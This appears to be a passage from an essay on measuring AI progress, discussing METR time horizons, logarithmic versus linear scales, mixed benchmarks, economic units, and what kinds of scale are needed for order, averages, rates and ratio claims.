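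The same step is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The scales can also differ widely on older models. In minutes, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On an early version of the capability index, it was about twice as large, though there was little data on GPT-3. Many people felt that the jump to GPT-5 was the smaller of the two.

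Lewis's last premise offers a reason for the exponential. The time people need may itself grow exponentially with difficulty:

time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose each level of difficulty takes a person ten times as long as the one before, so that tasks at successive levels take 1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes and about 17 hours. An AI system that mastered one more level each year would improve steadily, but its time horizon would grow tenfold each year. The exponential growth would then come from how human completion times rise with difficulty, not from how AI improves. Psychologists do find that the times people take on test questions differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts. METR's own engineers were also about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, but few people would call the engineers ten times as intelligent.

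This explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the logarithm is the right scale. The formula defines a level of difficulty as a tenfold increase in time, so treating those levels as equal steps is an assumption. Lewis accepts this and does not claim that the straight line is the true one. So nobody has a scale on which a unit always stands for the same amount of capability.

### Vaintrob's mixed bags of tasks

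Lizka Vaintrob makes a related argument about ordinary benchmarks, most of which are mixed collections of tasks. If a benchmark happens to include many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement in an AI system can produce a big jump in its score.

Vaintrob gives the example of a model that gains 20 percentage points, or 60 problems, on a set of 300 mathematics problems like those in FrontierMath. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that all 60 require. Someone has to look at the problems to find out, and by then the percentage is no longer useful. Combining benchmarks may not solve this problem, because benchmark makers tend to choose similar tasks. Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might count as about three independent ones.

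But Vaintrob is less worried about scores in natural units, such as the time horizon, the profit an AI agent makes, or how much faster people work with AI help.

### Hours, money and thermometers

That exception is the best reply to Lewis. An hour of skilled work has a price, so an employer may care about the difference between a five-hour task and a twelve-hour one even if nobody can say what that difference means for intelligence. Lewis largely agrees and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. The price customers will pay for a better model measures how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

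Measuring in units of time can still give a misleading picture of value. While time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI tools' effect on software engineers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, with many caveats. A good unit doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. One reader replied to Lewis that revenue is a "pretty nice number", and that on its current trend Anthropic will earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

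The index and the time horizon don't disagree, as another reader pointed out, because they express the same thing in different units. This follows from the two ways of writing the Rasch model. In chess, a gain of 400 rating points and a tenfold increase in the odds of beating any given opponent describe the same improvement. The odds of winning are close to what people mean by skill in chess, but for AI, people would still have to agree on which unit matters.

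A third reader defended measurement by pointing out that temperature scales once had a similar problem. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings between the points at which they had been matched, and scientists took a long time to develop a theory that resolved the disagreement. AI researchers might do the same. But the thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas the same AI progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another.

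### When order is enough

| Question | What the scale has to provide |
|---|---|
| Which system is better? | Order |
| Has a system passed the level at which a safety rule applies? | Order and a fixed reference point |
| Whose systems are better on average? | Equal steps |
| Is progress speeding up? | Equal steps |
| Is the new system twice as capable? | Equal steps and a true zero |

Michell acknowledges that most practical decisions based on psychological tests need only the order of the scores. A school that admits the 20 highest scorers would choose the same children if the publisher stretched the top of the scale. Likewise, a regulator can require safeguards for every system that does at least as well as a reference model without knowing how far above it each system is.

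Averages are less reliable, because the choice of scale can change which one is higher. Suppose one company has two models with time horizons of 4 hours each, and another has models with horizons of 1 and 9 hours. The second company has the higher average in hours, 5 against 4. If the horizons are first converted to doublings, the first company has the higher average.

Rates of progress depend on the unit in the same way. After Opus 4.6, another step as large as the last would bring the horizon to 19 hours if forecasters measure steps in hours, or to 29 hours if they measure them in doublings. Experience can still show which unit gives the steadier trend, and so far it has been doublings. A forecaster can use that trend to predict when systems will reach a horizon of 100 hours without believing that capability itself is doubling.

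"Twice as capable" also requires a scale with a zero, and nobody has defined zero capability. People who use the phrase usually mean a more specific quantity that does have a zero, such as task length, cost or number of errors. They have to say which one, because the same improvement can be a different multiple on each. A system that goes from 96% to 98% correct halves its errors but gives only about 2% more correct answers.
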